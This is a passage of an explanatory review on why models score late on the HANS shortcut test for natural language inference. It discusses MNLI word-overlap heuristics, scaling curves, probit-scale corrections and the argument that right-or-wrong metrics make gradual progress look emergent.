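# Why accuracy on shortcut tests in natural language inference rises late: emergent abilities, metric artifacts and U-shaped scaling

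## Natural language inference, its shortcuts and three kinds of scaling curve

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers in natural language processing use NLI as a benchmark because it tests how well a system handles meaning, including quantifiers, tense, pronouns and ambiguity, and requires no other difficult skill.

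Models can score well on NLI without understanding the sentences well. Many learn to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. On examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, weaker models score close to zero, and scores rise only in considerably stronger models. The late rise could reflect a real change in how stronger models process sentences, or it could come from how researchers score the models. The same question is part of a wider dispute over whether large language models gain abilities suddenly.

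### The task and its main dataset

Most of the models in this literature learned the task from MultiNLI, or MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The premises come from ten genres of American English, among them government reports, telephone calls and fiction. Three pairs from the corpus show the labels:

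| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. |
| Contradiction | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |
| Neutral | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |

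The labels are a little less clear-cut than the definitions suggest. Four extra annotators relabelled each pair in the development and test sets, and a majority vote decided the official label. One of the four, for example, thought that the cheese sentence followed from its premise.

The hypotheses are the part of the corpus that matters for shortcuts. A crowdworker wrote three for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The easiest way to write a sentence that the premise guarantees is probably to reuse the premise's own words, dropping a phrase or replacing "received" with "got". A sentence that might be true has to add something to the premise, and a false one has to change something in it. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) also attributes the link between word overlap and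 entailment to peculiarities in how the dataset was made.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts 2,419 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 are labeled entailment, so the rule "if all the words overlap, answer entailment" is right 89% of the time it applies. It applies to roughly 0.6% of the training set, and only 261 pairs contradict it. In 133 of those, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis has none ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can get these right by learning a second crude rule about missing negations, without giving up the overlap rule. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 of the training set, to teach a model that word overlap does not guarantee entailment.

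A rule of this kind is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or different test conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but falls to random guessing when the shapes move, because it learned to use location when its designers intended it to use shape. New pictures with the old layout cannot expose the problem, since both rules give the same answers on them. In-distribution accuracy (accuracy on held-out examples drawn in the same way as the training data) can miss shortcuts in NLI for the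 same reason.

The overlap shortcut appears to come from training on NLI examples rather than from pre-training on general text. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) found that pre-trained models favoured neither label before they were trained on labelled pairs, and that a few such pairs were enough to bias them toward entailment. The bias is mostly confined to pairs with complete overlap, where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. On these pairs BERT, a widely used language model, got 99.7% of the entailment pairs right but only 13.3% of the non-entailment pairs. When the overlap was at least 80% but not complete, the figures were 92.9% and 83.0%.

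### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. It targets three versions of the shortcut, which they call heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails every unbroken run of words inside it, and under the constituent heuristic, it entails every complete phrase in its parse tree. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before, so a model that relies on lexical overlap fails the tests for all three.

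| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

Each heuristic has five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. That makes 30 subcases, such as passives, conjunctions and relative clauses. Each template generated 1,000 pairs, so HANS holds 30,000 pairs, half entailment and half non-entailment. Contradiction and neutral share the non-entailment label because the line between them was often unclear for these sentences. The vocabulary is simple, and the nouns and verbs combine plausibly, so a model cannot spot a false hypothesis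 by its oddness. Pairs for the broader heuristics do not also fall under the narrower ones.

Half of the 30,000 examples are labeled entailment and half non-entailment. A model that always follows the heuristics answers entailment every time, so it scores 100% on the entailment half, 0% on the non-entailment half and 50% overall. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50% overall, but with about 50% on each half. Overall accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two models, and non-entailment accuracy, the score on the half where the heuristics give the wrong answer, is the more useful measure.

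McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) aligns words and ignores their order; ESIM reads the words in sequence; SPINN uses a parse tree; and BERT is a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. The table gives accuracy in percent. The entailment and overall columns are simple averages calculated from the six HANS scores they published for each model.

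| Model | MNLI test | HANS entailment | Non-ent., lexical overlap | Non-ent., subsequence | Non-ent., constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

All four models score close to what a model that only followed the shortcut rules would score. BERT's small lead is uneven. It got 39% on lexical overlap pairs with conjunctions (from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor") and 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object.

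HANS is harder than MNLI for untrained people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on the two halves, 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment, so their mistakes don't look like the models' mistakes. To test whether the models were capable of handling these sentences, McCoy and colleagues retrained all four on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT and ESIM then scored at least 99% on every part of HANS. DA still failed where word order matters, because it doesn't represent word order.

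Memorized templates could explain part of that success. When the researchers held some subcases out of the extra training data, BERT reached 97% on one unseen non-entailment type (sentences with prepositional phrases) but stayed at 0% on another (passives). Still, the experiment shows that BERT's architecture did not prevent a high score, and it suggests that the training data was the main reason for its earlier low score.

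The basic result has held up, but its exact size varies between studies. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a recent run of the smaller standard BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, with a spread of almost ten points around that last figure. Rajaee and colleagues measured 29.3% for BERT across the whole non-entailment half, compared with an average of 12% in the 2019 table. These differences between runs of nominally the same model are large enough to affect any curve drawn through these points.

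### Three curves

As accuracy on MNLI improves, accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS stays low and then rises steeply. SPINN, DA, ESIM and BERT score 67%, 72%, 77% and 84% on MNLI, and average 6%, 2%, 1% and 12% on the non-entailment half of HANS. Rajaee and colleagues found 48% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, at 87.2% on MNLI, whereas extrapolating from the four earlier models would suggest a score in the teens. Combining two studies exaggerates the jump, but the rise is still steep within Rajaee and colleagues' own measurements, where RoBERTa scores 3 points higher than BERT on MNLI (87.2% against 84.2%) and 19 points higher on non-entailment pairs. This curve tracks in-distribution accuracy, not model size, and Rajaee and colleagues used the base version of both models.

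*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, accuracy on a two-choice test might be 50%, 51%, 50% and 72% for models with 1, 8, 60 and 500 billion parameters (invented numbers). A real example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute and then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that other writers use the word more loosely, for any skill that a model's developers never explicitly trained. Only the definition based on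 size implies a particular shape for the scaling curve.

In inverse scaling, by contrast, performance on a task gets worse as models get larger and better at predicting text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected examples through a public contest that drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won cash prizes. In Redefine, one of the winning tasks, a prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as π standing for 462, and asks a question that depends on it. Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters score 71.5%, 64.7%, 56.7% and 44.1%. The larger models more often answer using the symbol's usual meaning.

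Sometimes accuracy falls as models grow and then rises again, which is called U-shaped scaling. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the PaLM models on all 11 prize tasks. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, a model must use a bet's odds to judge whether it was worth taking, after seeing examples in which the good bets also happened to win. From smallest to largest, the four PaLM models scored 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3%. Accuracy was U-shaped on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. Wei, Kim and colleagues speculate that mid-sized models have learned an easier task that resembles the real one, and that only large models do the real task instead.

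The pattern also appears in other generations of models and beyond text. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found inverse scaling in parts of every benchmark it covered for models that handle images and text. In 87% of the 171 affected combinations of model family and subtask, the curve changed direction. Some of these changes are presumably noise, since the smallest subtasks have about 20 questions and a few answers can change a curve's direction.

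HANS fits none of these patterns neatly, and the shape of its curve depends on which accuracy is plotted. Overall accuracy stays at 50% and then rises, which is the textbook pattern for an emergent ability. Accuracy on the non-entailment examples starts near 0%. A model that knew nothing about the task would get about half of these two-way questions right, so a score of 1% means the model is consistently following a wrong rule, not just lacking an ability. This low score resembles the bottom of a U-shaped curve whose left side is missing from the 2019 results.

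### A threshold or hidden progress

The stronger models may have crossed a threshold, or they may have improved steadily in a way that accuracy doesn't show, because it counts each answer only as right or wrong. Suppose that on a typical non-entailment pair, the correct label's log-odds over the wrong label are −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and +0.5 for five successive models. Each model improves on the last by the same amount, but only the fifth answers correctly. Some researchers hold that many reported emergent abilities are artifacts of this sort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

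Researchers routinely experiment on small models to predict how large ones will behave, and whether this works depends on the kind of scaling curve. If the underlying progress is steady, they can measure the margin in small models and estimate the scale at which it will cross zero, even while accuracy is still at the floor. If models really do cross a threshold, a finer score on the small ones gives no such warning. If the curve is U-shaped, small models are misleading, because their performance gets worse with scale before it improves.

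Mistakes of this kind have already happened. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example of Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's architecture and proposed one that reads text in both directions. Wei, Tay and colleagues report that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no such change, later beat chance on the test. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, performance on some tasks that looked like lasting failures in models of up to 280 billion parameters recovered in a larger one. Improvement can also reverse, as McKenzie and colleagues found with the task Prompt Injection, on which performance first improved with size and then declined.

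RoBERTa showed that better MNLI scores can come with a clear gain on HANS. A researcher who had only the accuracies of the four 2019 models would have reasonably concluded that better MNLI scores bring almost no gain. Those accuracies don't show whether the earlier models' margins already indicated otherwise.

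## How accuracy on HANS stays flat and then rises in fine-tuned models

The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019 differ in design as well as strength, and three of them score near zero on the non-entailment pairs, so it is hard to tell the shape of the curve from them alone. Several groups have since trained larger sets of models under more uniform conditions. In nearly all of these studies, the researchers took a model already trained on a large body of general text (pretraining) and trained it further on labelled MNLI pairs (fine-tuning).

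### The curve

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, compared six models. ESIM and a copy of BERT that starts from random weights have no pretraining. The other four are the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The ESIM scores come from earlier work. The researchers trained each of the other models five times for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), kept the version with the best in-distribution accuracy, and averaged the runs.

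They did the same for a second task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora are paraphrases, with PAWS in place of HANS. The sentence pairs in PAWS share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, like "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
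| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

From BERT trained from scratch to ESIM, MNLI accuracy rises by 10 points, but HANS accuracy doesn't rise. From ESIM to RoBERTa large, MNLI accuracy rises by another 11 points and HANS accuracy rises by 28.

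Accuracy on HANS can stay at 50% even when the models' answers change greatly, because a model that always answers entailment and one that picks at random among MNLI's three labels both score 50%.

The bend in the six-model curve could also mark the difference between two kinds of model, since both models on the flat part lack pretraining and all four on the rising part have it. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, evaluated four smaller BERTs that did have pretraining. From the smallest (4.4 million parameters) to the largest (41.7 million), MNLI accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.6%, while HANS accuracy stayed between 50.0% and 51.0%. BERT base, with 110 million parameters, reached 54.0% on HANS, and BERT large, with 340 million, reached 72.0%. The flat stretch therefore also appears within a single family of pretrained models, and Bhargava and colleagues conclude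 that extra size helps "only past a certain threshold".

### Size, pretraining data and training time

Several things change at once along this curve. BERT large has three times as many parameters as BERT base. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on ten times as much text (about 160 GB against 16 GB). Fine-tuning time varies too. Tu and colleagues' results allow a rough separation of the three:

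| Change | MNLI gain | HANS gain |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (BERT base to large) | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Larger model (RoBERTa base to large) | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| More pretraining text (BERT base to RoBERTa base) | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| More pretraining text (BERT large to RoBERTa large) | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Longer fine-tuning (BERT base, 2019 result to 2020 result) | 0.5 | 8.7 |

Each change raises accuracy much more on HANS than on MNLI. The last row is the least certain, because the 2019 and 2020 runs came from different research groups, and training code can affect HANS accuracy a lot. Bhargava and colleagues got 54% on HANS for BERT base with one training program and 69% with their own, at nearly the same MNLI accuracy.

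Accuracy on HANS can rise without an increase in parameters. The base version of ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in all its layers, has only 11 million parameters, about as many as the second-smallest BERT. Bhargava and colleagues measured 66.6% on HANS for ALBERT base and 51.0% for the second-smallest BERT. ALBERT base also scored more than 12 points higher on HANS than BERT base, despite a slightly lower MNLI score (83.1% against 83.7%).

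The method of fine-tuning also affects HANS accuracy, even when the pretrained model is the same and MNLI accuracy is similar. Bhargava and colleagues tried adapters, small trainable modules inserted into each layer while the pretrained weights stay fixed. RoBERTa base with adapters scored 86.3% on MNLI, about a point below the ordinary fine-tuned version, but only 57.2% on HANS, which is near chance and 16 points lower than that version. The adapter figure comes from one run, but the gap is wide and BERT large shows a similar one.

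The pattern is clearest over training time, because researchers can follow a single model. When Tu and colleagues tracked BERT base, its MNLI accuracy levelled off around the third epoch, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. Researchers usually stop after three or four epochs, and those who watch only MNLI have no reason to continue. Tu and colleagues kept the version with the best in-distribution accuracy, so they were choosing among versions that were nearly tied on MNLI but may have differed considerably on HANS.

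Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, studied the same effect in seven models. They used the one-third of HANS that tests the lexical overlap heuristic and scored the entailment and non-entailment pairs separately, after one epoch and after six. The figures are medians of six runs, in percent.

| Model | MNLI, 1 / 6 epochs | Entailment, 1 / 6 epochs | Non-entailment, 1 / 6 epochs |
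|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tiny | 64.0 / 68.6 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 0.2 / 2.7 |
| BERT mini | 71.8 / 76.0 | 95.1 / 63.7 | 3.8 / 35.3 |
| BERT medium | 79.0 / 81.0 | 84.6 / 70.8 | 13.4 / 33.7 |
| BERT base | 83.8 / 84.5 | 97.3 / 62.0 | 3.6 / 43.5 |
| BERT large | 84.9 / 85.8 | 91.1 / 82.6 | 27.6 / 68.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 85.9 / 87.1 | 99.4 / 98.0 | 9.7 / 76.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 87.8 / 89.3 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 81.4 / 92.4 |

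RoBERTa base shows the most striking change. Five more epochs raised its MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points and its accuracy on the HANS non-entailment pairs by 67 points, with almost no loss on the entailment pairs. A plot of HANS accuracy against MNLI accuracy would show a nearly vertical jump. Plotted against training time, the same change could look gradual, as BERT base's did in Tu and colleagues' epoch-by-epoch results.

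The smaller BERTs, by contrast, showed little or no ability to tell entailment from non-entailment. After six epochs, BERT mini answered entailment on 63.7% of the pairs where that is right and on 64.7% of the pairs where it is wrong. Its non-entailment accuracy had risen ninefold only because it answered entailment less often. BERT base did only slightly better.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the gap in accuracy between the two halves of HANS, which fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points for BERT base. But a model that guessed at random would have a gap of about zero, so a smaller gap is evidence of improvement only if average accuracy across the two halves also rises. BERT base's average rose only from about 50% to 53%, while BERT large's rose from 59% to 75% and RoBERTa base's from 55% to 87%. Their claim that longer training leads models to abandon the shortcut is therefore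 well supported for the three strongest models. The smaller ones abandoned it only in the sense that they stopped answering "entailment" every time, and they did not find a better rule.

### How the horizontal axis can bend the curve

The bend looks large, but part of it could come from using MNLI accuracy as the horizontal axis. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so as models approach that limit, equal improvements in skill add fewer points. This squeezes the strongest models together on the right of the plot, and anything that rises steadily with skill will look steeper there.

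Suppose that one skill drives accuracy on both an easy test set and a hard one, and that every model sits 1.5 standard deviations lower on the hard set. With invented numbers, models that score 68%, 78%, 85% and 89% on the easy set might then score 15%, 23%, 32% and 39% on the hard one. Between the first two models, hard-set accuracy rises 0.8 points for each point gained on the easy set. Between the last two, it rises 1.8 points, so the curve bends upward even though the same skill drives both scores.

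Researchers usually correct for this with the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The same difference in accuracy counts for more near the ceiling or the floor than in the middle. On this scale, the four invented models lie on a straight line.

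In many image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy on new test sets follows a nearly straight line when plotted against in-distribution accuracy on probit axes. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found an exception in *Accuracy on the Curve*. For each of six image datasets, they trained 500 models with different architectures, training times and settings, and compared accuracy on a majority group with accuracy on a minority group.

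In three of the datasets, a background feature was correlated with the label. For example, cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The minority group in these datasets consists of the exceptions, such as outdoor cats, which correspond to the HANS non-entailment pairs. In the other three, the minority was rare but there was no misleading feature. When Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, all six datasets gave a curve, which they call a moon shape. On probit axes, the curves became straight only for the datasets without a misleading feature.

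To check that the misleading feature was responsible, they ran a controlled experiment on photographs of birds, cars, horses and planes. The task was to separate things that fly from things that stay on the ground, and the misleading feature was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. They kept the total number of training images and the size of each group fixed, and varied only how strongly the feature correlated with the label. The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger. In some stretches, minority accuracy fell while majority accuracy rose, before both rose together.

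All of this evidence comes from images, so it can't show that text behaves the same way. MNLI is closely similar, though, with word overlap as the misleading feature.

The same calculation on Tu and colleagues' six models shows how much of the bend in their results the ceiling explains. The last two columns give the slope from the model in the row above, calculated as the gain on HANS divided by the gain on MNLI.

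| Model | MNLI, probit | HANS, probit | Slope, percentage points | Slope, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT from scratch | 0.46 | 0.00 | | |
| ESIM | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| BERT base | 1.02 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| BERT large | 1.09 | 0.57 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| RoBERTa base | 1.15 | 0.65 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 1.23 | 0.74 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

On a probit scale, the curve still goes from flat to rising. The rising part is about a third less steep, so compression near the ceiling does exaggerate the rise. No stretching of the horizontal axis could remove the flat part, because ESIM scores higher than BERT trained from scratch on MNLI but no higher on HANS.

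A thought experiment from Liang and colleagues gives another way to measure the bend. For each question, a biased coin toss determines which of two models answers. Changing the bias produces every point on the straight line between the two models' scores, plotted in percentage points. A mixture of BERT from scratch and RoBERTa large that matched ESIM's 78.1% on MNLI would score 63% on HANS. ESIM scores 49%, 14 points lower. If the line is straight on the probit scale instead, the shortfall is 13 points, so by this measure the ceiling accounts for only about one of the 14 points.

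The other sets of models show the same pattern more sharply. On probit axes, Bhargava and colleagues' BERTs gain 0.46 units on MNLI but only 0.03 on HANS from tiny to medium, then 0.25 on MNLI and 0.56 on HANS from medium to large. In Bandel and colleagues' results after six epochs, average accuracy on the two halves of HANS stays between 49% and 53% up to BERT base, then reaches 96% at RoBERTa large, while MNLI accuracy rises by less than 5 points.

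But the horizontal axis has a second weakness that the probit scale doesn't touch. MNLI accuracy is an average over all kinds of pairs, and counterexamples to the shortcut make up very little of it. If a share *r* of the test pairs are counterexamples, then

MNLI accuracy = (1 − *r*) × accuracy on the other pairs + *r* × accuracy on the counterexamples.

McCoy and colleagues counted 261 counterexamples in roughly 393,000 training pairs, so *r* is about 0.07%. If the test set has the same mix, a model that went from 0% to 100% accuracy on the counterexamples, and changed in no other way, would gain 0.07 points on MNLI, which is less than the difference between two training runs of the same model. In Liang and colleagues' setup, where the minority share is 10%, the same improvement would add 10 points.

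MNLI accuracy barely reflects what HANS measures. It is a rough indicator of general ability, and once a model has enough of that ability to learn from the counterexamples, HANS accuracy can change a lot while MNLI accuracy hardly changes. This explains some of the steepness of the rise but not the flat part, where MNLI accuracy changes a great deal and HANS accuracy doesn't.

### Learning from rare counterexamples

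Tu and colleagues suspected that stronger models do better on HANS because they learn more from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut. To test this, they ranked MNLI's contradiction and neutral pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then removed increasing numbers of pairs from the top of the ranking, retrained the models, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random pairs.

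Removing random pairs did not change HANS accuracy. Removing high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model, and once 6.4% of the training data was removed, most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa large did slightly better than the others. So the advantage of the pretrained models depends on a small part of the fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalize from patterns that are rare in the training set, but doesn't let them extrapolate to patterns that are missing from it.

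That slice is 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs, and nearly all of them have high but incomplete overlap. Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailment pairs in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise, while McCoy and colleagues count 261, presumably because the two groups matched words differently. The experiment shows that high-overlap non-entailment pairs as a group are necessary for the rise, but not that the few hundred complete-overlap pairs produce it by themselves.

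The same explanation accounts for the effect of training time. Tu and colleagues followed the training loss (the error that training reduces) on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. This loss took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than the average loss over all pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for MNLI as a whole. A rare pattern contributes little to each update of the model's weights, so the model needs more passes through the data to learn it. At first the shortcut reduces the error on most high-overlap pairs and adds little error overall. The exceptions make up much of the remaining error only later, once the model fits the easy pairs well.

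It is less clear why larger models should be better at this. Bandel and colleagues suggest that the ability comes from pretraining. They took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles, ranked them by the probability a group of GPT-2 models assigned to them, and measured how well BERT and RoBERTa filled in hidden words. On the most probable fifth of the sentences, BERT large was only 4% better than BERT base in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. On the least probable fifth, it was 15% better. RoBERTa large was 8% better than RoBERTa base on the most probable fifth and 33% better on the least probable.

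Larger pretrained models thus handle unusual text especially well before they see any NLI examples. This fits the idea that they learn better from rare patterns, but the evidence is a correlation between two abilities, and Bandel and colleagues present the link as speculation.

### Why PAWS does not show the same rise

In Tu and colleagues' table, accuracy on PAWS stays between 36% and 43% for all six models, and BERT from scratch does better than BERT base. If larger models were simply better at learning from exceptions, accuracy should instead follow a curve like the one for HANS. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would get 28% on PAWS, because 28% of its 677 pairs are paraphrases, so the models' scores are not a floor in the way that 50% is for HANS.

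Bandel and colleagues' separate scores rise slowly, with no jump. After one epoch, RoBERTa base got 9% of the non-paraphrases right, and after six epochs, RoBERTa large got 24%. The best model they tried, the large version of ELECTRA (a similar pretrained model), got 42% of the non-paraphrases right and 57% of PAWS overall.

Tu and colleagues offer two reasons. The Quora training set has fewer counterexamples, with 247 non-paraphrase pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and PAWS pairs are harder to learn. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complicated grammar. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 pairs from each set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached about 90% only with all the data.

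Their PAWS results also support the first reason. Training BERT base on the Quora pairs together with NLI datasets raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Accuracy fell to 38.2% when they deleted 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, but it fell by less than 2 points when they deleted 228 random Quora pairs instead. The NLI data helped mainly by making the model better at learning from the counterexamples.

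When accuracy on HANS starts to rise therefore depends on the test as well as the model. It depends on how many counterexamples the training data contains and how difficult their pattern is. Accuracy will rise early on a test made from simple templates if the training set has several hundred relevant counterexamples. On PAWS, the models in these studies may still be on the flat part of the curve.

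On the three parts of HANS, Tu and colleagues report that BERT base gets 75.8% on lexical overlap, 59.1% on constituent and 52.7% on subsequence pairs, while RoBERTa base gets 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are lexical overlap pairs. BERT base is well above chance (50%) on that part but barely above it on subsequence pairs, so the overall score combines at least two curves that start to rise at different points.

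### Larger and more recent models

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, extended the range considerably. They fine-tuned 19 models from five families, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, on the training sets that NLP researchers use most. Among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy, the best scores on the three parts of HANS were:

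| Part of HANS | RoBERTa base (Tu and colleagues) | Best of the models up to 13 billion parameters (Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Constituent | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Subsequence | 63.9 | 70.3 |

Lexical overlap is nearly solved, but accuracy on the other two parts has hardly changed, even though the largest of these models has about a hundred times as many parameters as RoBERTa base. (Gupta and colleagues also list a best score of 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be an error, since the three parts are equal in size and their best scores average 80%.) So for models that learn the task from the standard datasets, the late rise on HANS levels off at around 80% overall. On PAWS, the best model reached only 50.9%.

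That ceiling seems to come from the training data. Gupta and colleagues trained their 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowdworkers and a language model wrote together. The model's in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%, but it showed no serious drop on any of the three parts of HANS. If HANS accuracy were plotted against in-distribution accuracy, this model would lie far above the curve for MNLI, at about the same horizontal position as ESIM. The two models' in-distribution accuracies come from different test sets and are not strictly comparable, but the example suggests that the curve describes models trained on MNLI or similar data rather than models in general.

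Bhargava and colleagues ran a related experiment within MNLI. They used RoBERTa large to identify the training pairs on which its confidence in the correct label stayed low. When they trained the model on a subset made up mainly of those pairs, about a quarter of the full training set, it did well on both MNLI and HANS. Adding another 13% of the data, with more of the pairs that fit the shortcut, made it lose its HANS performance. They couldn't find any such subset for BERT base. The choice of training pairs can therefore move a strong model's HANS accuracy back down to the floor, but a weaker model may stay there whichever MNLI pairs it gets.

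Recent HANS results for fine-tuned models of this size are scarce, as researchers have turned to prompting much larger ones. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 74.5% for RoBERTa base, with a spread of 1.4 points over three runs. This is close to Tu and colleagues' 74.1% and to the 73.1% that Bhargava and colleagues got with the standard training program (77.7% with their own). For BERT base, *UNMASK* reports 52.4%, Tu and colleagues 62.5%, and Bhargava and colleagues 54.0% with the standard program and 69% with their own.

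The same 2026 experiments included a method that discourages use of the shortcut. The researchers trained a simple model on only the surface features suspected of being shortcuts, and used it to push the main model to learn what the simple one couldn't predict. The most effective version raised BERT base's HANS accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and lowered its MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa base gained only 4.1 points on HANS. BERT base's HANS accuracy changes the most with training code, training time and debiasing, and the curve also starts to rise around its MNLI accuracy of about 84%.

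## How a right-or-wrong score can make smooth progress look sudden

Tu, Bhargava, Bandel and their colleagues all measured performance on HANS by accuracy, which ignores how close the model came to choosing the other label. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scores of this kind produce many of the reported emergent abilities. They take Wei and colleagues' definition to mean that an emergent ability appears almost at once and at a scale that nobody could foresee. They argue that a family of models can seem to show both features while it improves gradually.

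### From single tokens to whole answers

The argument starts from the loss. Language models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is high when a model gives the correct next token a low probability. In many families of models, the loss falls smoothly as a power of model size. Schaeffer and colleagues write the loss of a model with *N* parameters as

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α,

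where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so larger models have a lower loss. The model's probability of choosing the correct token is then

*p*(*N*) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

which climbs smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the answer is *K* tokens long and the researcher gives credit only if every token is right. If the model's success on one token doesn't depend on its success on the others,

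accuracy(*N*) ≈ *p*(*N*)^*K*.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption does not hold for real models, but the curves it produces look much like the published ones. The table gives an example with invented values for a five-digit answer.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
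| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 16.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59.0% |

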